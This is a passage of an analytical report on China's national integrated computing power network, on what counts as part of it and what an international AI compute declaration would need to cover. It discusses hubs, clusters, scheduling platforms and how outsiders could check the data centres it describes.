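# What counts as part of China's national computing network, and what a compute declaration would have to cover

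## China's national computing network and the idea of declaring compute

China's national integrated computing power network (全国一体化算力网, the national network for short) is a state programme to link data centres across the country and schedule their computing capacity as a single system. It grew out of a 2021 plan to concentrate data centres in a few regions, several of them in the energy-rich west. In 2026 the Chinese leadership placed it alongside the water system and the power grid as basic infrastructure. Officials describe the network's purpose in some detail, but their descriptions contain no rule that an outsider could use to determine which data centres belong to it. Such a rule would become important if China and other states ever agreed to report their AI computing capacity to one another, because other states would need to know which data centres a report on the network covered in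 order to interpret it.

### Data centres, AI chips and units

A data centre is a building or campus that houses servers, along with the power, cooling and network links that keep them running. Ordinary servers rely on central processing units (CPUs), which handle varied tasks such as databases and payment systems. AI models need a narrower kind of processing, in which enormous numbers of multiplications and additions happen at once. AI chips are processors for this work, and the most common are graphics processing units (GPUs) such as Nvidia's H100.

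The glossary in the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023) is the most convenient source for official Chinese usage. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT, the industry ministry below) issued the plan with five other central bodies. The glossary defines compute as the ability of data-centre servers to process data and output the result. The national total is the sum of general-purpose compute, intelligent compute and supercomputing. Intelligent compute comes from AI chips, which include GPUs, chips that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture (FPGAs) and chips for one specific kind of task (ASICs). An intelligent computing centre combines these chips with CPUs on a large scale to train and run AI models, so a single site can add to more than one category.

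Capacity is measured in floating-point operations per second, or FLOPS. A PFLOPS is a thousand trillion operations per second, and 1,000 PFLOPS make 1 EFLOPS. The ministry estimates that 500,000 mainstream server CPUs or 2 million laptops deliver about 1 EFLOPS. An H100 delivers about 0.99 PFLOPS at 16-bit precision (FP16), so roughly 1,010 of them deliver 1 EFLOPS.

Precision is the number of bits a chip uses to store each number. Shorter numbers need less circuitry and memory traffic, so an AI chip performs more operations per second at 16 bits than at 32. A capacity figure is incomplete without its precision, and Chinese official figures do not always state it. In September 2026, *全国一体化算力监测落地 算力网建设提速* (2026), an article in the state-run economic newspaper 经济参考报, put China's intelligent compute at 2,185 EFLOPS (FP16) as of June. A week later, Xinhua's *China builds national computing network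 as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) gave the same number in English without the precision.

Omitting the precision can also make comparisons over time misleading. In 2023 the industry ministry and its partners wanted total compute to pass 300 EFLOPS by 2025, with 35 per cent of it intelligent, which comes to 105 EFLOPS, but they did not state the precision. The June 2026 figure is about twenty times as large. Much of the difference must be real growth, since the official total rose by 177 per cent in the latest year alone, but some of it may come from measuring at a different precision. Figures for single projects can have the same problem. According to 新华社's *“十五五”开局之年推进算力网建设观察* (2026), a feature from the state news agency, a complex under construction at Qingyang in Gansu province will hold more than 8,800 racks and supply 108,000 PFLOPS. That would equal about 109,000 H100s if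 the number is at FP16, but the agency does not say whether it is.

### The official definition

The official definition dates from the turn of 2024, when the National Data Administration, a central agency for data policy, answered reporters' questions about the programme. A local government in Inner Mongolia reposted the interview as 鄂温克族自治旗人民政府办公室's *深入实施“东数西算”工程 促进各类各区域算力资源一体化调运* (2024). The administration described the national network as digital infrastructure, based on information network technology, that promotes unified scheduling and operation of all kinds of computing resources across the country, on a large scale and at a high proportion. Scheduling means sending a computing job to whichever site has suitable free capacity.

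The administration also named four typical features. Intensive development (集约化) means building general-purpose, intelligent and supercomputing capacity on a large scale at the national hubs, so that the hubs serve as a "reservoir" for the country. Integration (一体化) means a national system of scheduling platforms that connects regional, provincial and city platforms and lets work move between regions and industries. Coordination (协同化) covers the division of labour, in which government guides, the market operates and all of society takes part. It also means that compute of every kind joins the scheduling system and is coordinated more closely with the electricity supply. Value creation (价值化) is the economic value gained from combining data, models and computing.

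中国日报网's *全国一体化算力网 national integrated computing power network* (2026), a vocabulary entry from May 2026, still gives the definition and the four features in almost the same wording, and it supplies the English name.

The administration defined the network by its function, which leaves open whether a company's private data centre is part of it. Officials often compare compute with electricity, and defining a power grid as infrastructure for sharing electricity across a country would leave a similar gap. A factory with its own generator also makes electricity, but that definition does not settle whether the generator is part of the grid, or whether being part of it requires a physical connection, a licence or a particular owner. In the Chinese definition, "all kinds of computing resources" suggests that nothing is excluded in principle, while "a high proportion" implies that some capacity will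 stay outside. The administration did not give a figure for that proportion.

The four features only partly narrow down what counts as part of the network. They are "typical" features, not conditions of entry, and they imply different scopes. The first suggests a location, the hubs, and the second suggests a connection. The third would include everyone, private firms among them, and the fourth sets no boundary.

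Experts close to the programme also define the network differently. In the 新华社 feature, Gao Wen, who directs Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, describes it as data centres, supercomputing centres and intelligent computing centres connected by fast links and available on demand. Yu Xiaoyu, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Macroeconomic Research, includes resources in the cloud, at the network's edge and in terminal devices. Yu's definition could therefore cover much smaller machines than the large facilities Gao describes, provided that the scheduling software can reach them.

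### From the hub plan to the "six networks"

The programme began as a response to where China's data centres were located. According to 环球网's *东数”真正“西算”还要过几关* (2023), about 80 per cent of the country's working data centres were in the big cities and the populous provinces around the internet's main exchange points, where land, water and power were expensive. The west had cheap land, a cool climate and more renewable energy than it could sell. In May 2021 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which is the central planning ministry, and other ministries issued a plan for national hubs that set out the "East Data, West Computing" (东数西算) project, which started in 2022. Its eight hubs are Gansu, Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, the Chengdu-Chongqing area, the Yangtze River Delta, the Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei region, and the Greater Bay Area, which takes in Hong Kong, Macao and part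 of Guangdong.

In December 2023 the emphasis moved from choosing sites for data centres to connecting them. Five authorities, including the NDRC and the National Data Administration, issued opinions on deepening East Data, West Computing and speeding up the national network. Later official texts cite these opinions as document 1779. Xinhua's *China accelerates building of national computing power network* (2023) reported that the main target was for the hubs to account for more than 60 per cent of the country's *new* computing power by the end of 2025. South China Morning Post's *China aims to bring mega computing network online by next year* reported that the hubs were to contribute most of the country's computing power by 2025. That is a larger claim, because a region can receive 60 per cent of each year's additions and still hold a minority of the total for years.

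The *Guidelines for National Data Infrastructure Construction* (2025), written by the NDRC, the National Data Administration and the industry ministry, support bringing places outside the hubs into the national network if they have plenty of green electricity. They also call for a national platform to monitor and dispatch compute.

The programme became a much higher political priority in 2026, the first year of the 15th Five-Year Plan. In April the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, named the national computing network as one of the "six networks" of national infrastructure, alongside water, next-generation power grids, next-generation telecommunications, underground urban pipelines and logistics. Officials now sum up the computing network's layout as "8+10+3", for eight hubs, ten clusters of data centres within them and three zones that coordinate computing with electricity.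 Xinhua describes the layout as "centered on" these places, which does not rule out members elsewhere.

None of this produced a membership rule, and as far as press accounts show, the central decisions of late 2026 didn't either. The State Council, China's cabinet, discussed the network on 11 September. *国务院常务会议研究算力网建设有关工作* (刘, 2026) lists only tasks: sensible siting, key technology, better monitoring and scheduling, and closer links to power and fibre. In October the party's cyberspace commission issued a five-year plan for informatization. 第一财经's *国家信息化“十五五”规划* (2026) reports that the plan calls for building the network faster and, as a secondary item, for research into computing in space. The November plan for next-generation telecommunications goes furthest, with three ministries calling for one national platform to monitor and schedule compute, according to 第一财经's *三部门：优化算力资源供给 构建“枢纽—区域—边缘”多层级算力设施架构*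 (2026). A single platform would at least give "connected" a single meaning, but the report mentions no duty to connect and no size above which a data centre must do so. The full plans could contain more than these news summaries, but the press would probably have reported a new legal definition of the network.

### Who runs what

Several bodies share responsibility for the network, which helps to explain why its boundary is vague. The NDRC coordinates the overall layout, and development and reform authorities receive filings for new projects. The National Data Administration supplied the definition and has a national monitoring platform, now in a test version at Pengcheng Laboratory. The industry ministry oversees telecommunications and runs a system of interconnection nodes and the China Computing Power Platform, which collects data from provincial platforms. The cyberspace and energy authorities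 assist.

The systems differ in what they cover. The interconnection plan, *算力互联互通行动计划*, covers "public" compute (公共算力), which is to receive standard identifiers and be broadly interconnected nationwide by 2028. This seems to exclude chips that a company keeps for its own models. The National Data Administration's definition is not limited to public compute.

Officials also differ on how far the monitoring has come. In June 2026 the NDRC's spokesperson, Li Chao, told a press conference that the technology and mechanisms for monitoring and scheduling compute still needed breakthroughs (中国网, *国家发改委谈全国一体化算力网建设*, 2026). Three months later, *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测* (林, 2026) reported an announcement that the industry ministry's platform had achieved unified monitoring of compute nationwide. The two statements concern different stages and perhaps different platforms. The September article lists unclear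 resource inventories among the problems the platform was meant to solve, so the government was until recently unsure of its own count.

Companies do much of the building, so the national network is not just a set of government machines. Li said that market forces would play the decisive role in the network's development, with the NDRC providing coordination and policy guidance (Zhang, 2026, *China to accelerate construction of computing power network*).

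### Declarations and scope rules

In a declaration regime, states report specified holdings to one another or to an international body, usually subject to checks. States have long used declarations in arms control, but declaring AI compute is still a proposal. The idea is attractive because the most capable AI models take very large numbers of chips to train, and chips in buildings are easier to count than algorithms or skilled people.

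Any such regime needs a scope rule, a clause defining which items or places a state must declare. It might cover every site with more than a certain number of AI chips, or every site on an agreed list. Leaving out a site breaks the agreement only if the rule covers that site, however many chips are there. The rule therefore gives a government that wants to hide capacity a reason to build it where the rule does not apply. The other parties must also be able to apply the rule themselves, or they cannot tell a permitted omission from a breach.

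The national network is a natural candidate for what China would declare under such a deal. It has a name, a map and official backing, and part of the counting is already under way. Xinhua reported that the national monitoring platform had connected about 70 per cent of the country's intelligent compute by July 2026. Beijing might also find it easier to declare a civilian programme it already advertises than to agree to a new survey of every server room in China.

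China's national computing network is meant to put idle capacity to use and lower the cost of computing. An AI company that runs its chips day and night on its own models has little capacity to share, and a military user has strong reasons to stay off a shared platform. Other states would probably care most about sites like these. China could therefore declare the whole network truthfully and still leave out the capacity that the agreement was meant to reveal. Whether a declaration would leave it out depends on what counts as part of the network.

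Officials, statisticians and outside analysts use four tests to decide whether a data centre belongs to the network. The location test is whether it stands in one of the eight national hubs. The connection test is whether it is linked to a state platform that monitors or schedules compute. The registration test is whether the investor has lodged a project filing, which records a planned investment and goes to development and reform authorities before construction. The ownership test is whether the state or a state-owned company owns it.

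A hypothetical private company has 20,000 AI chips in a city outside the hubs. It filed its project with the provincial planners, trains its own models and has never joined a state platform. It counts as part of the national network only under the registration test. It would also count under the location test if it had built in the Inner Mongolia hub, and under the ownership test if it were sold to a state-owned telecoms operator. The chips would supply about 20 EFLOPS (FP16) in every case, assuming H100 performance.

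## Location in a national hub

Under the location test, a data centre belongs to the national network if it stands in one of the eight national hubs. This can be hard to check from an address and a map because Chinese officials use "hub" for areas of very different sizes. The largest is the hub region, which can be one province or several. The cluster (集群) is the area within the region where planners want large data centres to concentrate. The start-up area (起步区) is the set of counties, districts or industrial parks within the cluster where construction officially begins. A data centre can therefore be in a hub region but outside its cluster.

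### Region, cluster and start-up area

The layers go back to the 2021 hub plan, *全国一体化大数据中心协同创新体系算力枢纽实施方案*, which limited the number of clusters in each hub. During the initial phase, a hub that crossed provincial borders could in principle have up to two clusters, and a hub within a single province could have one. These limits allowed twelve clusters in total, and by February 2022 the NDRC and its partners had approved ten, which completed the layout, according to the State Council's website. Their approval letters also named the start-up areas.

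| Hub | Cluster | Start-up area |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou | Huailai county, Zhangbei county, Xuanhua district |
| Yangtze River Delta | Yangtze Delta integrated demonstration zone | Qingpu (Shanghai), Wujiang (Suzhou, Jiangsu), Jiashan (Zhejiang) |
| Yangtze River Delta | Wuhu | Jiujiang district, Yijiang district, Wuwei city |
| Greater Bay Area | Shaoguan | Shaoguan High-Tech Zone |
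| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu | Shuangliu district, Pidu district, Jianyang city |
| Chengdu-Chongqing | Chongqing | Sites in Liangjiang New Area, the Western Science City and the Chongqing Economic and Technological Development Zone |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | Horinger New Area, Jining Big Data Industrial Park |
| Guizhou | Gui'an | Gui'an Electronic Information Industrial Park |
| Gansu | Qingyang | Xifeng data industry park |
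| Ningxia | Zhongwei | Western Cloud Base in Zhongwei Industrial Park |

Only the start-up areas have reasonably firm boundaries. The letters give no comparable outer boundary for the clusters, and the hub regions are identified by names that already have other meanings. The Greater Bay Area usually means Hong Kong, Macao and nine cities around the Pearl River Delta, but the hub's only cluster, Shaoguan, is in northern Guangdong, outside that area. The hub region may include more of Guangdong than its name suggests, or the cluster may belong to the hub without being in the region. A scope rule covering "sites in the Greater Bay Area hub" would have to specify which is the case before anyone could apply it to a data centre elsewhere in northern Guangdong.

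Hubs within a single province also have layers. In 2022 Gansu's provincial government wanted new large data centres to be built, in principle, inside the planned area of the Gansu hub, and to concentrate in the Qingyang cluster until 2025. A data centre in Lanzhou, the provincial capital, is in Gansu and perhaps in the hub, but not in the cluster. Press reports often merge the layers. For example, *甘肃获批建设国家算力互联互通区域节点* (2026), an article in the provincial newspaper 甘肃日报, reports more than 215,000 PFLOPS for the Gansu hub, nearly 10 per cent of the national total, without separating Qingyang from the rest of the province.

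Officials and journalists also use "hub" and "cluster" for places that are not on the national list. 张 and 徐 (2026) describe the city of Jiujiang in Jiangxi province as a "provincial core computing hub node". China Daily's *Shanxi accelerates development of national computing power hub* (2025) is about a province outside the eight national hubs. Xinhua's *Riding AI boom, NW China emerges as key computing hub* (2026) describes an "Advanced Computing Cluster" at Hami in Xinjiang, which is not one of the ten national clusters. A declaration that used these words without attaching the official list would invite disputes.

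### Sites in Beijing and Jiangsu

Suppose a company runs 10,000 AI chips in a data centre in the city of Beijing. The site is in the Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei hub region but outside the hub's only cluster, which is in Zhangjiakou, a separate city in Hebei province. It is therefore also outside the start-up area. If the company moved the chips to Huailai county in Zhangjiakou, just beyond Beijing's border, they would be inside all three boundaries. If it moved them to a Zhangjiakou district that the approval letter does not list, they would probably be in the cluster but not in the start-up area.

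State media do not always count Beijing as part of its own hub. In *算力网加速织就 八大枢纽各展所长* (2026), China Central Television described the hub as "right next to Beijing" and ready to take on the capital's demand, with a one-way delay of under 2 milliseconds from Zhangjiakou. In that usage, the hub is Zhangjiakou and does not include the company's Beijing site.

The 2021 hub plan gives some support to both readings. It treats data centres inside cities separately from clusters and reserves urban space for moderately sized "edge" facilities, which serve users who cannot tolerate delay. Beijing's glossary of data-centre terms (2022) limits an edge data centre to 100 standard racks. At about 2.5 kilowatts per rack, 10,000 H100s would need the equivalent of about 5,000 standard racks, so the hypothetical site is far bigger than the plan intended for the city. But the plan also supports scheduling urban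 data centres and clusters together, which makes sense only if the urban ones are also part of the hub.

In Jiangsu, a rich coastal province north of Shanghai, the choice of boundary affects much more capacity. In 经济日报's *加快构建全国一体化算力网* (2026), the regional economist 张学良 describes the Yangtze Delta hub as a division of labour in which Shanghai concentrates on high-value applications, compute trading and cross-border data, while Jiangsu, Zhejiang and Anhui add capacity and industrial uses. An intelligent computing centre in Nanjing's Jiangbei New Area is therefore in the hub region but outside both clusters, because Wuhu is in Anhui and the demonstration zone's start-up area reaches Jiangsu only at Wujiang, the southernmost district of Suzhou.

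Jiangsu had 284 working data centres at the end of 2025, with 65.51 EFLOPS of intelligent compute, according to the Jiangsu provincial government's *Jiangsu’s Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026). All of that counts if "hub" means the region, but only the data centres in Wujiang count if it means the start-up area. Yangzhou, which is outside both clusters, opened its own platform in October 2026 to match computing with green electricity. 科技日报's *全国首个城市级算电协同平台投运* (2026) puts the platform's capacity at 16,000 PFLOPS in 24 resource pools.

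### What hub status changes

The central government attaches different rules to different layers, most clearly in the *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划* (2024), an action plan on low-carbon data centres. The plan calls for strengthening the "rigid constraint" of the East Data, West Computing layout, under which new large and very large data centres should go first to the hubs' *clusters*. It also repeats the 60 per cent target for new compute, which covers compute of all kinds and applies to hub *regions*. The Beijing site with 10,000 chips would go against the siting priority but still help to meet the target.

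The start-up areas have different targets. 闫晶 (2024), a researcher at the Shanghai development and reform institute, writes in *长三角枢纽算力电力协同机制研究* that data centres there should fill at least 65 per cent of their racks on average and keep power usage effectiveness at or below 1.25. This ratio is a site's total electricity use divided by the electricity that reaches its computing equipment, so lower is better.

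If the figures refer to regions, the hubs probably met the 60 per cent target for new compute, at least for intelligent compute. 张学良 puts their share of national intelligent compute above 80 per cent in March 2026, when the national total was 2.5 times what it had been a year earlier. Even if the hubs had held all of China's intelligent compute at the start of that year, they would have needed about two-thirds of the additions to end it with 80 per cent. It is harder to judge whether they met the target because of the policy, since the hub regions include Beijing, Shanghai and the Pearl River Delta, where many AI companies would have built anyway.

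Hub status brings benefits, mostly to clusters, as well as obligations. Under the 2021 plan, eligible projects in a cluster can get help with energy quotas, and hubs have priority for policy trials and internet exchange points. The 2024 action plan caps power usage effectiveness at 1.2 for data-centre projects in the hubs, compared with 1.25 for large new data centres generally. Under the same plan, new data centres in the hubs are expected to get more than 80 per cent of their electricity from green sources.

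None of this forces a company to build in a hub. Despite the phrase "rigid constraint", the siting rule sets a priority, and officials elsewhere have discretion over how to apply it. Gansu's provincial government relied on withholding incentives. Its 2022 measures, which define a large data centre as one with at least 3,000 standard racks, direct cities and counties, in principle, not to offer land or tax concessions to new data centres outside the Qingyang cluster. A developer willing to pay full price could still apply, but the project would face the same energy review as other new projects.

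Approvals elsewhere suggest that the priority is weak in practice. In 2023, two years after the hub plan, Shanghai's commission for the economy and information technology (上海市经济信息化委, 2023) listed proposed data centres that met its construction guidelines. The list included three projects in Pudong and one in Minhang, each with 3,000 racks and a design load of 18 megawatts. All four are in the Yangtze Delta hub region, but Shanghai's part of the start-up area is Qingpu, on the other side of the city.

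Companies have also built on a large scale outside the hub regions. In 2025 the environmental bureau of Datong, in Shanxi, approved a substation for the second phase of a computing centre belonging to Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business. The substation is to have three 150 megavolt-ampere transformers, two in use and one in reserve (大同市生态环境局, *关于火山云太行算力中心项目二期工程220kV输变电工程环境影响报告表的批复*, 2025). At full load, the two working transformers could power about 200,000 H100s, assuming they supplied nothing else and each chip needed roughly 1.5 kilowatts including cooling. This is an upper limit, because operators leave a margin and the approval covers only the power supply, not what the centre will run. Even with a quarter as many chips, the centre would be among the larger sites that a rule limited to hubs would miss.

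### How the boundary moves

The planners left the map open to change. The 2021 plan provided for more national hubs "as development requires" and limited clusters only in the initial phase. The 2023 opinions envisaged wider start-up areas. A location rule tied to "the national hubs" would therefore change whenever Beijing changed its list, without any decision by the other parties to an agreement.

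The biggest change so far is the addition of the three computing-electricity coordination zones in the "8+10+3" layout. These zones have plentiful renewable power, and planners want data centres and power stations to develop together there. 科技日报's *全国一体化算力网加快建设* (June 2026) reported the NDRC's count of three zones without naming them, as did Xinhua in September.

Xinjiang is almost certainly a pilot province for coordinating computing with electricity. 新疆日报's *算力起势* (2026) reports that the region is on the list and has the same policies as the eight hubs. Heilongjiang, in the far north-east, is very likely another. In *推动算电协同布局深度融合* (2026), 常钰 of the provincial academy of social sciences calls it a pilot province in much the same terms.

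The third is probably Qinghai, though the evidence is weaker. The province is outside the eight hubs and rich in solar and hydroelectric power. 张 (2026) reported in *AI缺电有了新解法！这家产业园刚获批竟吸引百亿元投资* that a park for coordinating green electricity and computing won approval in April 2026 in Qinghai's Hainan prefecture (not the island province). By July, companies had filed 17 projects in the park, with planned investment of more than 16 billion yuan. An approved park fits the role, but it does not prove that the central government has designated the province.

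Officials count the zones separately from the hubs, so capacity in the zones does not count as hub capacity. 第一财经's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the National Data Administration described the network as resting on eight hubs and three zones. 常钰 writes that Heilongjiang has joined the national layout of hub nodes, which could suggest that it is now a full hub. That would make nine hubs, but China Central Television still counted eight in late October. Xinjiang's position is also ambiguous, because a region can receive the hubs' policies without the title. A declaration would include Xinjiang if it covered "areas that receive national hub policies" but not if it covered "the eight hubs".

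The amounts are still small. Xinjiang aims to pass 60,000 PFLOPS by the end of 2026. In Qinghai, a single China Unicom park has 17,000 PFLOPS, which 新华网's *绿电赋能国产算力* (2026) puts at more than 70 per cent of the province's capacity. Qinghai therefore has at most about 24,000 PFLOPS. Xinjiang's target and Qinghai's maximum together equal roughly 4 per cent of China's intelligent compute in June 2026, excluding Heilongjiang. The share could rise quickly if cheap electricity continues to attract builders.

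### Chongqing's machines in Xinjiang

Chongqing, a municipality in the south-west, is half of the Chengdu-Chongqing hub and has its own cluster. It also has a scheme called "Xinjiang compute into Chongqing" (疆算入渝) to use computing capacity in Xinjiang, about 2,000 kilometres away. The city's big-data bureau (重庆市大数据发展局) set out the idea in a 2025 draft, *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案（2025—2027年）*. Chongqing would be the "shop in front", where customers buy computing, and Xinjiang the "factory behind", where most of the machines would run on cheap local power.

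One customer is Changan Automobile, a Chongqing carmaker. *算电协同（上）* (杨静 and 张昊哲, 2026) reports that a company in Yiwu county, Hami, provides it with 2,000 PFLOPS over a dedicated interprovincial line. Changan uses the capacity to train self-driving models, and the results return to Chongqing. China Central Television presents this kind of arrangement as an achievement of the Chengdu-Chongqing hub.

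The chips that provide this capacity are in Xinjiang, outside every hub, but the customer and the platform that schedules capacity for the scheme are in Chongqing. A strict test based only on where the chips are would exclude the capacity from Chongqing's hub, although the hub's own officials have reason to count it.

Chongqing's targets appear to include compute outside the hub. In the final plan of June 2026, 重庆市人民政府办公厅, the municipal government's general office, gives the city 30,000 PFLOPS of "schedulable" intelligent compute in 2025 and aims for 50,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2027. The draft had defined this measure as all the intelligent computing resources that the hub schedules centrally, wherever the machines are. The final plan does not divide the total between Chongqing and Xinjiang, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the 100,000 will be inside the hub.

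This could cause a declaration to count some chips twice or omit them. If Chongqing reported what it schedules and Xinjiang reported what it hosts, the chips in Hami would appear twice. If Chongqing reported only machines on its own territory and the agreement covered only hubs, the Hami chips would not appear at all. The parties could avoid both errors by assigning every chip to the place where it physically stands and covering the whole country, but then being in a hub would no longer determine what counts.

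The problem is likely to grow, because East Data, West Computing is meant to separate users from machines. In its 2024 action plan, the central government encouraged eastern and western regions to pair up and create "computing enclaves" (算力飞地), in which one region uses or invests in capacity located in another. Yangzhou's platform can also send flexible jobs to the west. A government that wanted to move capacity outside the scope of a hub-only declaration could do so under a policy it already promotes.

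### What outsiders can check

Location is useful mainly because other states can check it without China's help. Satellites can photograph the big buildings, cooling equipment, substation and power lines that a large data centre needs. Arms-control treaties have used limits on areas for a similar reason.

Power records make a site's location easier to check. Volcano Engine's substation in Datong needs two overhead lines, one 10.4 kilometres long with 28 towers and the other 35.3 kilometres long with 100. A row of 100 towers would be hard to hide, and the city published the route's endpoints. For a computing park in Xinxing, a city in the Hami area, the local authority's environmental approval (2025) gives the coordinates of a 50-megawatt solar plant's site to fractions of a second of arc. It also records an 11.2-kilometre line from the plant to the park's substation, so an analyst who found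 the panels could follow the line to the park.

Such records should become more common as dedicated power lines spread. By the end of September 2026, local authorities had approved 12 projects to connect computing facilities directly to green power, according to 人民日报海外版's *全国已批复算力设施绿电直连项目12个* (2026). But China has no obligation to other countries to publish these approvals. If they became evidence against China in a treaty dispute, officials could stop posting them, and other countries would have to rely on satellites.

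Satellites work less well for small sites. Xinhua's report from Hami describes hundreds of servers in a room of 200 square metres. If each server held eight AI chips, as training servers often do, a few hundred would hold a couple of thousand chips. Such a room would be very hard to spot from above if it were inside an ordinary office block in Beijing. Even at a large site, images and power records give little information about which chips a building contains, so they support only a rough estimate of capacity.

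Location also does not show who owns the chips, who uses them or whether they are connected to anything else. A military computing centre in Beijing would pass the location test on the regional reading, even if it had no link to any scheduling platform. Volcano Engine's centre in Datong fails on every reading, whatever it connects to. The Yiwu machines also fail, although they already serve a company inside a hub over a dedicated line.

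## Connection to a state monitoring or scheduling platform

Under the connection test, a data centre belongs to the national network if it has a link to a state platform that monitors or schedules compute, however far it is from a hub. The machines at Yiwu in Xinjiang would count if the Chongqing platform that schedules them is a state platform. A military computing centre in Beijing with no outside links would not count. Chinese officials have not settled which platforms qualify or what kind of link is enough.

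### The platforms

At least five sets of platforms work on a national scale, and many provinces and cities run their own.

Of the state platforms, the National Data Administration's monitoring platform, at Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, can most reasonably be called the network's own. Wang and Wu (2026) report in *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network* that it covers the ten clusters and some places outside the hubs. Deng Qing, who directs the laboratory's work on the network's ecosystem, told them that any scheduling first requires real-time data on where compute is, how loaded it is and how much of it is in use. More than 20 organisations that schedule compute joined the platform in August 2026. They include the cloud businesses of China Mobile and China Telecom, an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Guizhou Big Data Group, according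 to *打通算力孤岛破解调度壁垒* (贵州广播电视台, 2026).

The China Computing Power Platform is older and is tied to the industry ministry. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the ministry, began developing it with industry partners in 2017 (中国证券报, *算得快更要用得好*, 2025). Its founders include central and local government, state-owned enterprises and private investors (Zhu, *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform*, 2025). Ten provincial platforms had joined by August 2025, and the goal was to connect all 31 by 2028. The announcement of nationwide monitoring in September 2026 suggests that the work is ahead of schedule, although 林 describes "orderly" progress towards linking the 31 and does not explicitly say that every province has joined. The platform also has a marketplace, the "compute supermarket", where more than 200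 suppliers offer over 2,000 products.

The same ministry is building a separate system of interconnection nodes. Officials call its structure "1+M+N": one national node and multiple regional and industry nodes. The ministry had approved 17 regional nodes by September 2026, 经济参考报 reported. The ministry's construction plan, *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案* (2026), divides each regional node in two. Companies build the commercial side, which finds capacity and matches it with customers. The local communications administration, which regulates telecoms, builds the systems that issue identifiers and monitor operations. Industry nodes are company platforms that connect to a regional node. Shanghai's notice on industry nodes, *关于组织开展国家算力互联互通行业节点建设的通知* (2026), requires the builder of an industry node to have registered capital of at least 50 million yuan. It also requires the operator to hold a telecoms licence,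 unless the operator is a public institution.

The National Supercomputing Internet began with supercomputers and now also offers AI chips. By August 2025, it had linked more than 30 large computing centres, and a consortium of over 200 members backed it. A year later it had 250,000 GPU cards and 3.5 million CPU cores, according to 钛媒体's *国家超算互联网入驻国家数据局算力网监测调度试验验证平台* (2026).

The state-owned telecoms operators have their own schedulers. China Mobile calls its system the "computing network brain" (算网大脑), and China Telecom's is Xirang (息壤). Both combine the operator's own machines with capacity from outside suppliers. In 2025 China Mobile had dozens of such suppliers and 61 EFLOPS in total.

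CAICT's *算力互联网体系架构研究报告（2025年）* (2026) describes the result as "strips" and "blocks". The strips are the operators' networks, each of which runs across the country but stays within one company. The blocks are local governments' platforms, each of which pools one region's capacity. The blocks remain fairly independent of one another because their interfaces differ.

### How far the platforms share data

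The platforms exchange some data, and more links have been added since the summer of 2026. The Supercomputing Internet and several operators' cloud businesses joined the monitoring platform in August, so one machine can belong to several systems. 人民日报客户端's *超六成算力纳入监测，一体化算力网如何建？* (2026), an article from the People's Daily app, describes a supercomputer in Zhengzhou with 100,000 Chinese-made accelerator cards. It is part of the Supercomputing Internet's core node and is also connected to the national network's scheduling system.

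Provinces can report through two channels as well. Ningxia was among the first ten to join the China Computing Power Platform, and in September 2026 its scheduling platform was connected to the National Data Administration's. Shanghai has one platform for monitoring and scheduling and another for interconnection, each with its own enquiry line. In June 2026 the city's data bureau and communications administration used a single notice, *关于征集第一批算力生态合作伙伴的通知* (2026), to recruit suppliers for both platforms.

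Provinces seem to be linking their platforms gradually. In a 2025 draft, the Chongqing Big Data Development Bureau (重庆市大数据发展局) planned to link the city's scheduling platform to one platform outside the city that year, three by 2026 and five by 2027. China has 31 provincial-level regions, so even five links would leave Chongqing far from being part of a single system.

It is less clear how much data the two central platforms share. In the same week of September 2026, the industry ministry's conference announced unified monitoring of the whole country, while 人民日报客户端 reported that the National Data Administration was monitoring just over 60 per cent of compute. If the ministry's platform covered all compute and passed on all its data, the Administration's figure should have been close to 100 per cent. Either the exchange is incomplete, or the two bodies mean different things by monitoring, or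 both.

The three-ministry plan of 17 November 2026, *新一代通信网建设实施方案* (2026), calls for a single national platform, which is supposed to end this overlap. The industry ministry, the cyberspace administration and the NDRC, which oversees the National Data Administration, signed the plan with the State Council's approval, so both sides of government with overlapping platforms have committed to a single one.

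The commitment takes up a single clause, however. The published version, which the ministries abridged, does not name an operator, set a date for the platform or explain what will happen to the existing ones. The new platform could replace them or sit above them and collect their data. The ministries addressed the plan to provincial governments, central government bodies and central state-owned enterprises, but not to private companies. For now, the plan mainly confirms that no unified platform existed in November 2026, despite what the September announcements implied.

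### Four degrees of connection

A data centre can be "connected" to any of these platforms in at least four ways.

| Degree | What passes between site and platform | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reported capacity | A total, perhaps with the type of chip | A supplier tells a city platform that it has 2,000 PFLOPS |
| Live monitoring | Regular data on capacity, load and utilisation | The display at Pengcheng Laboratory |
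| Listing for sale | An offer that customers can find and buy | A product in the "compute supermarket" |
| Dispatch | Customers' jobs, which run on the site's chips | A research job on the Supercomputing Internet |

Reporting capacity commits the owner to very little, because the figure can become outdated without anyone noticing. Live monitoring reveals how busy the site is, which a competitor or a foreign government might want to know. Listing capacity for sale obliges the owner to sell some of it, though not necessarily much. Dispatch lets another party's software assign some of the chips' work.

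Sites do not always move through the degrees of connection in order. A company with 20,000 chips can advertise 200 of them in a marketplace and disclose nothing about the rest. A supercomputing centre can take jobs through the Supercomputing Internet for years before it appears on the monitoring platform.

Some computing work is dispatched through these platforms. The Supercomputing Internet delivered about 10 billion core-hours in 2024, a core-hour being one processor core working for one hour, and the average utilisation of its member centres rose by 40 per cent, according to 中国证券报. Much of this was probably scientific computing on CPUs. For AI chips, the best evidence comes from the operators' trial networks, which had more than 60 EFLOPS and had supplied over 16 million card-hours by the end of 2025, according to 中国信通院. If every card were an H100, 60 EFLOPS would be about 60,600 cards,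 and 16 million card-hours would keep them all busy for eleven days. If the cards were weaker, there would be more of them and each would have worked for fewer days. Unless the trials had only just begun, most of the connected capacity must have spent most of its time idle or on work from outside the trials.

### What the official figures measure

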